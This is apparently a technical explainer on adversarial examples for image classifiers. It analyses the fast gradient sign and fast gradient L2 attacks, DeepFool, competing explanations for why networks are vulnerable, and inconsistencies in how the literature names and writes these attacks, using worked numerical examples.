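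Convexity (the loss curving upwards in every direction) gives a weaker guarantee of the same kind. A convex function never falls below its first-order approximation, so if the loss is convex within the budget, FGS raises it by at least ε‖∇J‖₁. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) assumes local convexity instead of the usual local linearity, and reports that convexity emerges during training, though typically not early on. The two assumptions lead to the same perturbation for one-step attacks.

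With more than two classes, FGS can miss the best attack even when every score is linear. Softmax regression, the multi-class version of logistic regression, turns the scores into probabilities pₖ, and the gradient of its loss is

∇J = Σₖ pₖ (wₖ − w_y)

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss combines the directions towards all the rival classes, weighted by their current probabilities. The best attack moves the input towards only the rival class with the nearest boundary.

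Take an input at (0, 0) and three classes with these scores:

- Class 1: 0
- Class 2: 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2
- Class 3: −x₂ − 0.6

The classifier picks class 1. Raising both features by 0.5 produces a tie with class 2, so any budget above 0.5 is enough to change the label. But class 3 is initially more probable than class 2 (0.33 against 0.08), and it makes the second entry of the gradient negative. FGS therefore moves to (ε, −ε), where class 2 still scores −2 and class 3 doesn't overtake class 1 until ε exceeds 0.6. At ε = 0.55, FGS fails even though raising both features by 0.55 would change the label.

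### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start their explanation of adversarial examples with a linear model. If it has n features and its weights have a mean absolute value of m, then ‖w‖₁ = m·n, and a sign step changes the score by

ε · ‖w‖₁ = ε · m · n

(They give the perturbation as sign(w), without the factor ε, but the result needs that factor.)

For a 784-pixel image with m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, an average pixel changes the score by only 0.005, but all the pixels together change it by 3.92. In a two-class logistic regression, a change of that size would lower the probability of the correct class from 95% to 27%.

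Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel. When all the weights have the same size, 0.05, the standard deviation of the change in score is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14, which is 28 times smaller than the change from the sign step.

Goodfellow et al. then propose that neural networks are also linear enough for the same attack to work, because people design them that way to make them easy to train. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so both are made of straight pieces. Sigmoid units curve, but practitioners tune sigmoid networks so that the units mostly operate in the nearly straight middle of the curve. This became known as the linear explanation of adversarial examples, and it replaced an earlier suspicion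 that deep networks were vulnerable because they were so nonlinear.

### The 2014 results

In the best-known demonstration, a step of ε = 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. This step equals the smallest change possible in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues measured error rates on two smaller image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

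| Classifier | Data | ε | Error under FGS | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Without an attack, the logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6%. The maxout network's error rate under attack was 89.4%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing among ten classes. However, its average confidence was 97.6%, so its predictions were not random guesses.

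MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so a budget of ε = 0.25 is a quarter of the full range. Goodfellow and co-authors defend this by arguing that the digits are almost pure black and white and that people can still read them after the attack. Preprocessing left the CIFAR-10 values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so ε = 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the range from dark to bright.

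Two further experiments tested other explanations. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of attacked digits, though averaging the networks should have removed any accidental weaknesses specific to each one. The second experiment tested whether classifiers are vulnerable because they never learn what a real digit looks like. The attack raised the error rate of the MP-DBM, a model that also learns the distribution of the inputs and so should have coped better, from 0.88% to 97.5%.

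The radial basis function (RBF) network is the exception in the table. It gives a class a high probability only near a learned centre, and the probability falls with distance in every direction. Its average confidence was 60.6% on clean test images and 1.2% on the attacked images it got wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks naturally immune, in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled.

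FGS is a poor test of an RBF network's robustness. The attack relies on the gradient at x staying roughly the same over the whole step, which is least likely when the classifier is strongly curved. An attack that recomputed the gradient along the way might have found inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence. RBF networks also generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and co-authors tried deeper versions, every model curved enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training data.

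### Training on the attack

Because FGS is cheap, a trainer can attack every batch of images as training goes along. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of two losses:

½ J(x, y) + ½ J(x + ε · sign(∇J), y)

After this training, a maxout network's error rate on FGS examples was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary one. Some of the improvement could be due to the network's size, because the adversarially trained network had 1,600 units per layer instead of the usual 240, and the paper says only that the 89.4% came from "this same kind of model". Training with random noise of the same size made little difference. The error rate was 86.2% when ε was randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and 90.4% when the noise was drawn evenly from between −ε and ε.

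Penalising the weights was no substitute for adversarial training. Unlike the ε‖w‖₁ term inside the worst-case loss, an ordinary ℓ1 penalty keeps its full effect when the classifier is confidently right. Adversarial training of maxout networks on MNIST worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 was too strong, and the network got stuck with an error rate above 5% on its training data.

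The 17.9% error rate was an early success, but the adversarially trained network's error rate rose to 19.6% when Goodfellow and co-authors tested it on adversarial examples made on the original network. It therefore misclassified these examples slightly more often than examples made from its own gradient. An optimal white-box attack would do at least as well as a transferred one, so the single step was missing some perturbations that would have worked. Later attacks with many steps exposed this weakness in one-step training and testing.

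### Evidence for the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues plotted all ten of a maxout network's class scores for an image of a 4 as ε grew along the FGS direction. The scores were piecewise linear, and the wrong labels held over wide ranges of ε. This is good evidence against the idea that adversarial examples occur only in tiny isolated regions, but it comes from a single image. Maxout networks are piecewise linear by design, so the informative result is how long the linear pieces looked.

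They also used the linear explanation to account for transfer, the tendency of one model's adversarial examples to fool another. If different networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data, they should make the same mistakes. To test this, the researchers gave examples made on a maxout network to softmax regression and to an RBF network. On examples that both it and the maxout network misclassified, softmax regression picked the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the RBF network was 54.3%.

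With nine wrong classes, random agreement would be about 11%, so both figures are high. The gap between them fits the linear explanation. But the RBF network also agreed with softmax regression 53.6% of the time, and that kind of agreement has a more ordinary explanation, which is that some digits look alike. A 4 resembles a 9 more than a 0, and any reasonably accurate classifier has probably learned this.

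### The boundary-tilting objection

The main early criticism came from Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They first object to the argument that small changes to many pixels add up to a large change in score. The change in score does grow with the number of pixels, but if the images and weights otherwise look the same, the score itself grows in proportion.

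They checked this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear SVM on each version. The ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool 99% of the test images grew from 4.6 to about 31. Spread evenly over the image, either perturbation changes each pixel by about 0.16. The enlarged digits contained no new detail, so the test shows only that the number of pixels doesn't matter by itself. A photograph with more independent detail could behave differently.

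They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. Every image is 100 × 100 pixels with random noise in its left half. The right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM learns weights near 0 on the left and equal weights on the right, which we can scale to 1. A white-right image then has a score of 2,500 relative to the boundary. A sign step of ε = 0.25 across the 5,000 pixels in the right half lowers the score by 1,250, half of what the attacker needs. Reaching the boundary takes ε = 0.5, which turns the right half an even grey that a person couldn't assign to either class.

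The toy problem refutes Goodfellow and co-authors' claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples. It does not refute their more careful statement that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. ε·m·n is how far the score moves, but we also need to know how far it had to move to change the predicted class.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation concerns the angle of the boundary. Suppose the training data have two features, with x₁ = 1 for one class and x₁ = −1 for the other, and x₂ = 0 always. Compare two linear classifiers without bias:

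| Weights | Errors on the data | ℓ2 distance to the boundary | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | none | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 10) | none | 0.0995 | 0.091 |

The second boundary is tilted along a direction in which the data don't vary. It gives every training and test point the same label as the first, but it is about ten times closer to the points, and an attacker can cross it by moving mostly along x₂. If the data vary a little in that direction, tilting changes few labels. In one of their examples, where the variance is a million times smaller along the tilting direction, turning the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels.

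They measured the effect on real digits by training linear SVMs to tell 3s from 7s with different values of the constant C, which weights training errors. The angle between the SVM's weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7 rose from about 4° at the smallest C to about 83° at large C. Test error was lowest at an intermediate value, C = 0.01. At larger values, the SVM overfit, and its adversarial perturbations became smaller and more like random noise.

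With moderate C, the perturbation that fools a linear model on MNIST is easy to see and resembles an average 3 minus an average 7. The one that fools GoogLeNet is invisible and looks like noise. From this contrast, Tanay and Griffin hypothesise that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of overfitting by tilting, though they say they don't know how to regularise these networks effectively. Their experiments show that a linear classifier can produce either kind of perturbation, so linearity alone can't explain why GoogLeNet's looks the way it does.

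### Counting the straight pieces

A more direct test is to check whether networks are linear over the distance of an attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) does this exactly for ReLU networks, which are linear as long as no ReLU unit switches between on and off. The algorithm follows a straight line through the input space and finds every point where a unit switches. These points divide the line into pieces on which the network is linear.

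The researchers counted the linear pieces along lines from test images to FGS examples that had fooled the network. The lines crossed many pieces, whereas they would have crossed only one if the network were linear around the image. The researchers then compared the number of pieces per unit of distance with the number along a random perturbation of the same size. For ordinarily trained networks in one set of tests, the FGS direction usually had more pieces than the random one, with a median FGS-to-random ratio of 1.36 and the middle half of the ratios between 0.99 and 1.76.

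Many breaks need not matter if the slope hardly changes at each one, and Sotoudeh and Thakur concede that the explanation does not require exact linearity. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path and found an average difference of over 250%. They conclude that the first-order approximation is poor over this distance.

That figure mixes changes in length with changes in direction. A gradient that kept its direction but grew to three and a half times its original length would also differ by 250%, and FGS would then do *more* damage than predicted. The exact change in the loss along the attack is

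J(x + δ, y) − J(x, y) = ∫₀¹ ∇J(x + tδ) · δ dt

FGS raises the loss whenever this integral is positive. A successful attack therefore shows that the signs of the gradient at x remain useful, on average, over the whole step, but not that the gradient is constant, the network is nearly linear, or no better step exists.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines. This is hard to reconcile with the view that networks are fragile because they are too linear, and easier to explain if the cause is a steep loss. The predicted rise in loss under FGS is ε‖∇J‖₁, so a network that is perfectly linear near x but has a small gradient is hard to fool within a small budget. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) still uses vulnerability to FGS to measure how linear a network is. The robust networks in Sotoudeh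 and Thakur's tests were more linear, so this measure could rank networks in the wrong order.

### Proofs for untrained networks

Proofs about networks with random weights have since supported something like the linear explanation. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) that one step along the gradient is enough to flip the output of such networks. The step's ℓ2 length is roughly ‖x‖₂/√d, or about 1/28 of the input's ℓ2 length when d = 784. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends one-step results of this kind to other activation functions.

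Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reached the same scale for convolutional networks, the standard type for images. A simplified version of their proof has three parts, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output at x has size at most a.
- The gradient at x has length at least C.
- Anywhere within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient differs from the one at x by at most C/3.

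The gradient's length is therefore at least 2C/3 within that distance. An attacker who follows the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the output changes sign. Daniely and Mehalel's full proof shows that a single step also works.

The third part is a usable form of local linearity, in which the gradient may change but not by enough to spoil the attack. The theorem covers untrained networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth nonlinear functions, which excludes ReLU. Training could make a large difference, and the gradients in Sotoudeh and Thakur's trained networks changed far more than the proof allows. The steps in these proofs also follow the gradient itself, not its sign. Their perturbations would fit an ℓ∞ budget of the same numerical size, but the proofs don't show that FGS finds a successful perturbation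 within that budget.

### Explanations since 2025

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several proposed causes, including local linearity, the shape of decision boundaries in high dimensions, and the use of features that predict the class well but are easy to disturb.

One newer candidate explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. "Feature" here means a property that the network represents as a direction in a hidden layer, not an input value such as a pixel. If a layer with 20 dimensions represents 100 features, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is usually harmless because few features are active at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are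 Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can make the interference add up. If 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target's apparent activation by 0.5.

This is the same ε·m·n argument, applied to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. In that sense, superposition refines the linear explanation more than it replaces it, and it adds a reason why so many small overlaps exist.

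Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small models trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, apart from a dip where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

On ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the second direction. A sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks a layer's activity into separate features) reconstructed robust versions more easily, which they take as a sign of less superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds attacks exploiting the same kind of interference in small models and in vision transformers, but concludes only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that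 it is necessary.

The ResNet18 result has another possible explanation. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training makes a network abandon features that small perturbations can easily disturb, so it has fewer features to store and needs less superposition. The dropped features had higher average interference than those the networks kept, so the two explanations overlap. But if this one is right, lower superposition could be partly a by-product of robustness, and the ResNet18 experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

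*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) similarly describes gradient attacks as finding features stored in a network's weights and adding them to the input. It also uses a theoretical model to suggest why larger networks are often more robust.

Another explanation is that the set of images a network assigns to each class extends in nearly every dimension of image space, so every image is close to every class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated the dimension of the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, and for an ordinary network the set had about 3,060 dimensions. By the same measure, real photographs of a class had about 10. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were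 more robust, as this explanation predicts.

The estimate of 3,060 depends on how the set was sampled. The sampling started from images of pure random noise, followed the gradient towards the class, and stopped once the network was confident. Random noise already varies in all 3,072 dimensions, so if a small change is enough to make the network confident, the samples remain almost pure noise and the measured dimension is bound to be high. The high dimension could then be another sign of the fragility it is meant to explain. In a control test with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, a string of gibberish gave about the same dimension as meaningful descriptions, which fits this suspicion.

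Salvatore and colleagues also support their account with a simplified model that treats each class region as an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid goes from few dimensions to all 3,072, its expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50, which is a distance of about 7. The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so a typical image in this model is still about four times farther away than the attack can reach.

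## The fast gradient attack and its ℓ2 limit

The fast gradient attack (FG) takes one step of length ε along the input gradient:

δ = ε · ∇J/‖∇J‖₂

Dividing by ‖∇J‖₂ gives the direction a length of 1, so ε is the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. FG changes each pixel in proportion to its entry in the gradient, whereas FGS changes every pixel by the same amount. FG's proportional changes suit an ℓ2 limit because doubling the change to a pixel doubles its contribution to the loss (to first order) but quadruples its contribution to the squared ℓ2 norm, so large changes are worthwhile only at pixels with large gradients.

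*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that, for a smooth loss, FG comes close to the most damaging ℓ2 perturbation when ε is small. The step raises the loss by ε‖∇J‖₂, which falls short of the highest loss within the budget by an amount of order ε². Halving ε therefore halves the increase in loss but cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. The result doesn't give the size of the shortfall at a particular ε, which depends on the curvature of the loss. It also applies only to the loss within a fixed budget, not to the distance to the decision boundary.

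Bhagoji and colleagues introduced the fast gradient (FG) attack to measure perturbations to neural networks in ℓ2, as in their SVM attack, because the fast gradient sign (FGS) attack uses ℓ∞. The two attacks measured in ℓ2 still differ in strength, because the SVM attack finds the smallest perturbation that causes misclassification, while FG only approximates it in a single step.

### Earlier uses of the same step

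Bhagoji and colleagues presented FG in April 2017 as their own modification of FGS, but the step was at least eleven months old by then. The mathematics behind it dates back at least to 2015, when *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* used the dual norm to find the worst small perturbation under a general norm, which includes ℓ2 as a special case.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, trained networks against perturbations with an ℓ2 limit and with an ℓ∞ limit, but did not give the formula for the ℓ2 step. They aimed to reduce errors on ordinary MNIST digits. The test error was 0.708% with the ℓ2 limit, 0.788% with the ℓ∞ limit and 1.11% with plain training. The first two error rates differ by only eight digits in 10,000, and these figures do not measure resistance to attack.

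In May 2016, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow gave the formula in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They write the perturbation as −εg/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct class. This is FG, because the loss is minus that log-probability. They applied it to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent words. An attacker can change the words but presumably can't reach the embeddings, and the perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any words, so they recommend the method only for training better classifiers. They also had to keep the scale of the embeddings fixed, because otherwise the network could have made them so large that a perturbation of length ε no longer mattered.

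*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, November 2016) lists the same step as "fast grad. L2". It credits the step to Miyato and co-authors but cites their 2015 paper, which lacks the formula. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) printed the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps side by side in the same month that Bhagoji and colleagues published theirs. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018), also credits Miyato and co-authors. Bhagoji and colleagues added the short name and the comparison with SVMs.

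Kurakin and colleagues tried the step as training material for Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and it did poorly. They tested the network with a sign step towards the class that it considered least likely:

| Training | Accuracy at ε = 2 | Accuracy at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.8% | 29.5% |
| On the ℓ2 step | 44.0% | 22.5% |
| On the test attack itself | 73.5% | 73.9% |

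(The network in the middle row had also trained for fewer steps than the other two.)

One possible reason is the size of the perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues expressed ε in grey levels from 0 to 255 and drew it from a range that ended at 16. If they used the same ε in the ℓ2 formula, as the printed version suggests, the training images were almost clean. Inception v3 takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, so each image contains 268,203 numbers. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 16, spread evenly over all of them, changes each by about 0.03 grey levels, while a sign step with ε = 16 changes each by 16.

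### One step under several names

The names in this literature are easy to confuse, partly because "fast gradient" occurs in all of them:

| Name | Perturbation |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient, fast gradient L2, normalised gradient | ε · ∇J/‖∇J‖₂ |
| Fast gradient value | a multiple of ∇J |
| Fast gradient L∞ | ε · ∇J/‖∇J‖∞ |
| Fast gradient sign | ε · sign(∇J) |

*Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016) introduced the term "fast gradient value" for an attack that uses the raw gradient as its direction and chooses the scale separately. This attack is the same as FG if the scale gives the perturbation an ℓ2 length of ε, but not if the attacker multiplies every input's gradient by the same constant.

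Kurakin and colleagues also use the name "fast gradient L∞" for an attack that differs from FGS. The largest change to any pixel is ε in both, but fast gradient L∞ changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so most pixels change by less. To first order it raises the loss by ε‖∇J‖₂²/‖∇J‖∞, which is never more than the ε‖∇J‖₁ that FGS achieves, so there is little reason to use it under an ℓ∞ budget.

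Some sources mix up the formulas. Merkel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks*, names FGS and fast gradient value together but gives only the formula for FGS. The manual for CleverHans, a software library of attacks, has a more serious slip. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, print the fast gradient sign method as

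x + ε · ∇J

The formula omits the sign function, so it describes a step along the raw gradient. This step is neither FGS nor FG, and ε no longer fixes the perturbation's size in any norm.

The raw gradient is short where the classifier is confident. In two-class logistic regression, its length is ‖w‖₂ times the probability of the wrong class, so a raw step is 50 times shorter when the classifier is 99% sure than when it is undecided. But an attacker needs a longer step for confident inputs, because they lie farther from the boundary.

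### What normalising discards

FG takes a step of the same length at every input, however steep the loss is. This fixes the problem with confident inputs, but ε does not indicate how far a particular input is from the boundary. For a linear score that distance is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, so a minimum-norm attack needs both the score and its slope. An attacker can still search along the FG direction for the point where the label changes, which takes a few extra evaluations of the network.

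Equal steps don't have equal effects, either. Miyato and co-authors worked out in 2015 how much an ℓ2 step can change the predicted probabilities of a logistic regression. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), the change is approximately

½ · p(1 − p) · ε²‖w‖₂²

where p is the probability of one of the two classes. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so the same small step has about 25 times less effect in the second case.

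### The direction is right for two classes

Bhagoji and colleagues summarise the intuition behind FG as "first order approximation to direction of smallest perturbation". This is correct for two classes. The gradient of the logistic loss is −y · ∇f times a positive number, where f is the score and y is +1 or −1, so normalising it gives −y · ∇f/‖∇f‖₂. For a linear score, ∇f is w, so FG points in the same direction as the optimal SVM attack and reaches the boundary when ε = |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. For a two-class network, FG points straight at the flat boundary the network would have if ∇f were the same everywhere, so the only error comes from the curvature of f.

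If the attacker used the hinge loss on which the SVM was trained, the gradient would be zero for every correctly classified input with a score above 1 in absolute value, and FG would have no direction in which to move the input. The SVM attack avoids this problem by using the score itself.

### With more classes, the gradient is a blend

For linear scores g_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k, FG uses the same softmax gradient as FGS, a blend of the directions towards all the rival classes:

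∇J = Σₖ p_k (w_k − w_y)

The formula comes from differentiating the cross-entropy loss, ln(Σₖ e^(g_k)) − g_y. The logarithm gives Σₖ p_k w_k and the last term gives −w_y. Because the probabilities p_k add up to 1, these combine into Σₖ p_k(w_k − w_y). A rival class contributes more to this sum if it has a high probability or a long difference vector w_k − w_y.

In the earlier three-class example, the input is (0, 0) and the optimal attack moves it by 0.35 along the first feature, into class 2. The probabilities of classes 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.461, 0.229 and 0.309, so

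∇J = 0.229 · (2, 0) + 0.309 · (0, 1) ≈ (0.458, 0.309)

This points 34° away from the best direction. FG crosses into class 2 after a distance of 0.422, which is about 21% more than necessary. No curvature is involved, because every score is linear and every boundary is flat. FGS moves both features equally and crosses at an ℓ∞ size of 0.35, which is an ℓ2 length of 0.495. (FG crosses at (0.35, 0.236), so in ℓ∞ the two attacks tie here.)

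The stated intuition can therefore fail even for a linear classifier when there are more than two classes. Taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient helps but doesn't remove the problem. At (0.35, 0), where classes 1 and 2 tie, class 3 still has a probability of 0.25, and the gradient points about 18° away from the perpendicular to the boundary.

The blend also depends on something that has no effect on the labels. Multiply all the weights and biases by the same positive number. The boundaries stay where they are, but the probabilities change, and FG changes direction with them:

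| All scores multiplied by | FG distance to a new label | New class | Excess over 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.394 | 2 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.422 | 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.516 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.402 | 3 | 15% |

As the multiplier grows, almost all of the remaining probability goes to the class with the second-highest score, which is class 3. FG then moves toward class 3, although class 2 is nearer. Two classifiers that agree on every input can therefore appear to differ in robustness under FG just because one is more confident.

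FG always moves toward at least one boundary, unlike the shortcut of stepping against the predicted class's weight vector, which sometimes moves away from all of them. Along the gradient, the rival classes' scores rise relative to y's on average, weighted by their probabilities. At least one rival's score must therefore rise relative to y's, and with linear scores it exceeds y's if the budget is large enough.

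The extra perturbation FG needs because of the blend depends on the weights. Suppose there are ten classes with perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, and the nine rivals have equal scores. FG then moves toward all nine boundaries equally and needs an ℓ2 perturbation about 34% larger than the optimal attack does. This figure rises with more classes but stays below about 41% in this symmetrical case.

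Merkel's experiments show how much the blend varies between inputs. He trained single-layer networks with softmax outputs, where the gradient varies between images only through the probabilities and the true class. For each pixel, he compared the size of the gradient with the sum of the absolute weights attached to that pixel. On MNIST test images, the correlation was 0.92 when gradient sizes were averaged over all images, but only 0.52 on average for single images. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.91 and 0.33. A network's gradient at a particular image can therefore look quite different from the average, even though its weights are fixed.

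### When the network is almost certain

The gradient can also be written as

∇J = (1 − p_y) · Σₖ qₖ (w_k − w_y), summed over the rivals

where qₖ = p_k/(1 − p_y) is class k's share of the probability that y leaves over. Normalising cancels the factor 1 − p_y, so in exact arithmetic a confident classifier is no obstacle to FG. The direction depends only on how the rivals share what is left, even if that is a millionth of a percent.

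Rounding, however, can make the gradient's direction wrong before the gradient reaches zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the score of y is about 17 higher than the others. Programs usually compute the gradient from the probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for y and 0 for the other classes), so the entry for y becomes zero while the tiny entries for the other classes stay nonzero. The computed gradient is then Σₖ p_k w_k over the other classes, without the −w_y term, and normalising scales this wrong vector to the full length ε. When the score of y is more than about 100 higher than the others, their probabilities also round to zero, and the FG formula divides zero by zero.

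A network can therefore resist FG simply because its scores are large. Multiplying the scores by 100 would often defeat the attack without moving the decision boundary.

### Changing the loss

An attacker can avoid both the blending and the rounding by working with the scores before softmax. One option is to maximise the lead of the best rival over the true class:

max over k ≠ y of g_k(x), minus g_y(x)

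For linear scores, the gradient of this loss is w_l − w_y, where l is the highest-scoring class other than y. The gradient doesn't shrink as the classifier becomes more confident, and multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change its direction. Bhagoji and colleagues used a loss of this kind for their Carlini–Wagner attack, but not for FG.

With this loss, the attack still chooses the rival class by score rather than distance. In the three-class example, it moves toward class 3 and needs a step of 0.4, which is smaller than FG's step but 14% larger than the optimal attack's.

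Another option is to keep the cross-entropy loss and aim at a chosen class t, by stepping against the gradient of −ln p_t. For linear scores the direction is

w_t − Σₖ p_k w_k

If the classifier is nearly certain of y, the sum is close to w_y, so the step points almost straight at the boundary between y and t, and the gradient doesn't vanish. The classifier in the example is only 46% sure of class 1, but the method already works well there. Here are all the directions together:

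| Direction | Unit step | ℓ2 distance to a new label | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal SVM attack | (1, 0) | 0.350 | 2 |
| FG aimed at class 2 | (0.98, −0.20) | 0.357 | 2 |
| Score difference with the best rival | (0, 1) | 0.400 | 3 |
| FG | (0.83, 0.56) | 0.422 | 2 |
| FGS | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.495 | 2 |

The attacker doesn't know in advance that class 2 is the class to target. Trying every other class takes nine gradients instead of one when there are ten digits, and 999 when there are 1,000 classes.

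The "hot/cold" method of Rozsa and colleagues has a similar aim. It pushes the image towards one chosen class and away from the current one. The method sets the target's score to |g_t|, the current class's score to −g_y and all others to zero, then backpropagates these values to the image. For linear scores this gives the direction |g_t|w_t − g_y w_y. This direction points straight at the boundary only if the two scores have the same size, so the method has its own bias.

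Their example of a handwritten 9 suggests that blending doesn't always require a much larger perturbation. The raw gradient turned the 9 into a 4 with a perturbation of 0.196, in their measure of ℓ2 size per pixel. Hot/cold needed 0.198 when aimed at 4 and 0.239 when aimed at 2. This is one image, and hot/cold isn't optimal either, but a single rival should dominate the gradient when a digit resembles only one other digit.

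### The ℓ2 step in recent theory

Recent theoretical work still uses gradient steps. Daniely and Mehalel's 2026 proof for untrained convolutional networks follows the gradient of a single output, so it doesn't combine gradients from rival classes. The simplified version of the proof allows the attacker twice the distance that would be enough if the network were linear, to compensate for changes in the gradient along the way.

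## DeepFool, which repeats the SVM attack on a neural network

The fast gradient attack moves every input the same distance, whether the boundary is near or far. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2015, first estimates the distance to the boundary. It treats the network as a linear classifier around the current input and applies the exact attack to that classifier. If the label hasn't changed, it repeats the process from the new point.

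### The algorithm

The network gives class k the score g_k and labels the input x as y. The current point z starts at x.

1. For each rival class k, compute the difference between the two score gradients, v_k = ∇g_k(z) − ∇g_y(z).
2. Estimate the distance to each rival's boundary as d_k = (g_y(z) − g_k(z)) / ‖v_k‖₂.
3. Pick the rival l with the smallest estimate and move z by d_l · v_l/‖v_l‖₂.
4. If the network still labels z as y, go back to step 1. Otherwise stop, and multiply the total perturbation z − x by 1.02.

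These are the formulas for the linear SVM, with v_k in place of the weight difference w_k − w_y. On a linear classifier, DeepFool therefore needs one step, and its perturbation is longer than the minimum only by the 2% added at the end. On the networks of 2015, it usually needed fewer than three steps.

DeepFool handles each rival class separately, so it avoids mixing their directions as the fast gradient attack does, but it needs a gradient for every class at every step. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, estimate that it takes about 2CK passes through the network for C classes and K steps. With three steps, that is 60 passes for ten digits and 6,000 for a classifier with 1,000 classes.

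### Newton's method on a circle

With two classes, DeepFool is a form of Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0. With one feature, Newton's method moves to where the tangent at the current point reaches zero, then repeats. With several features, the tangent plane reaches zero along a hyperplane, and DeepFool moves to the nearest point on it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that numerical analysts already knew this version as the normal flow method.

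Take f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, whose boundary is a circle of radius 1, and start from (2, 0). The gradient is (2x₁, 2x₂), so every step runs along the first axis:

| Point | f | Gradient length | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| (1.25, 0) | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 0.225 |
| (1.025, 0) | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 0.0247 |
| (1.0003, 0) | 0.0006 | 2.0006 | 0.0003 |

The true distance is 1, and after three steps the perturbation has length 0.9997. The error shrinks from 0.25 to 0.025 to 0.0003, the fast convergence that makes Newton's method popular.

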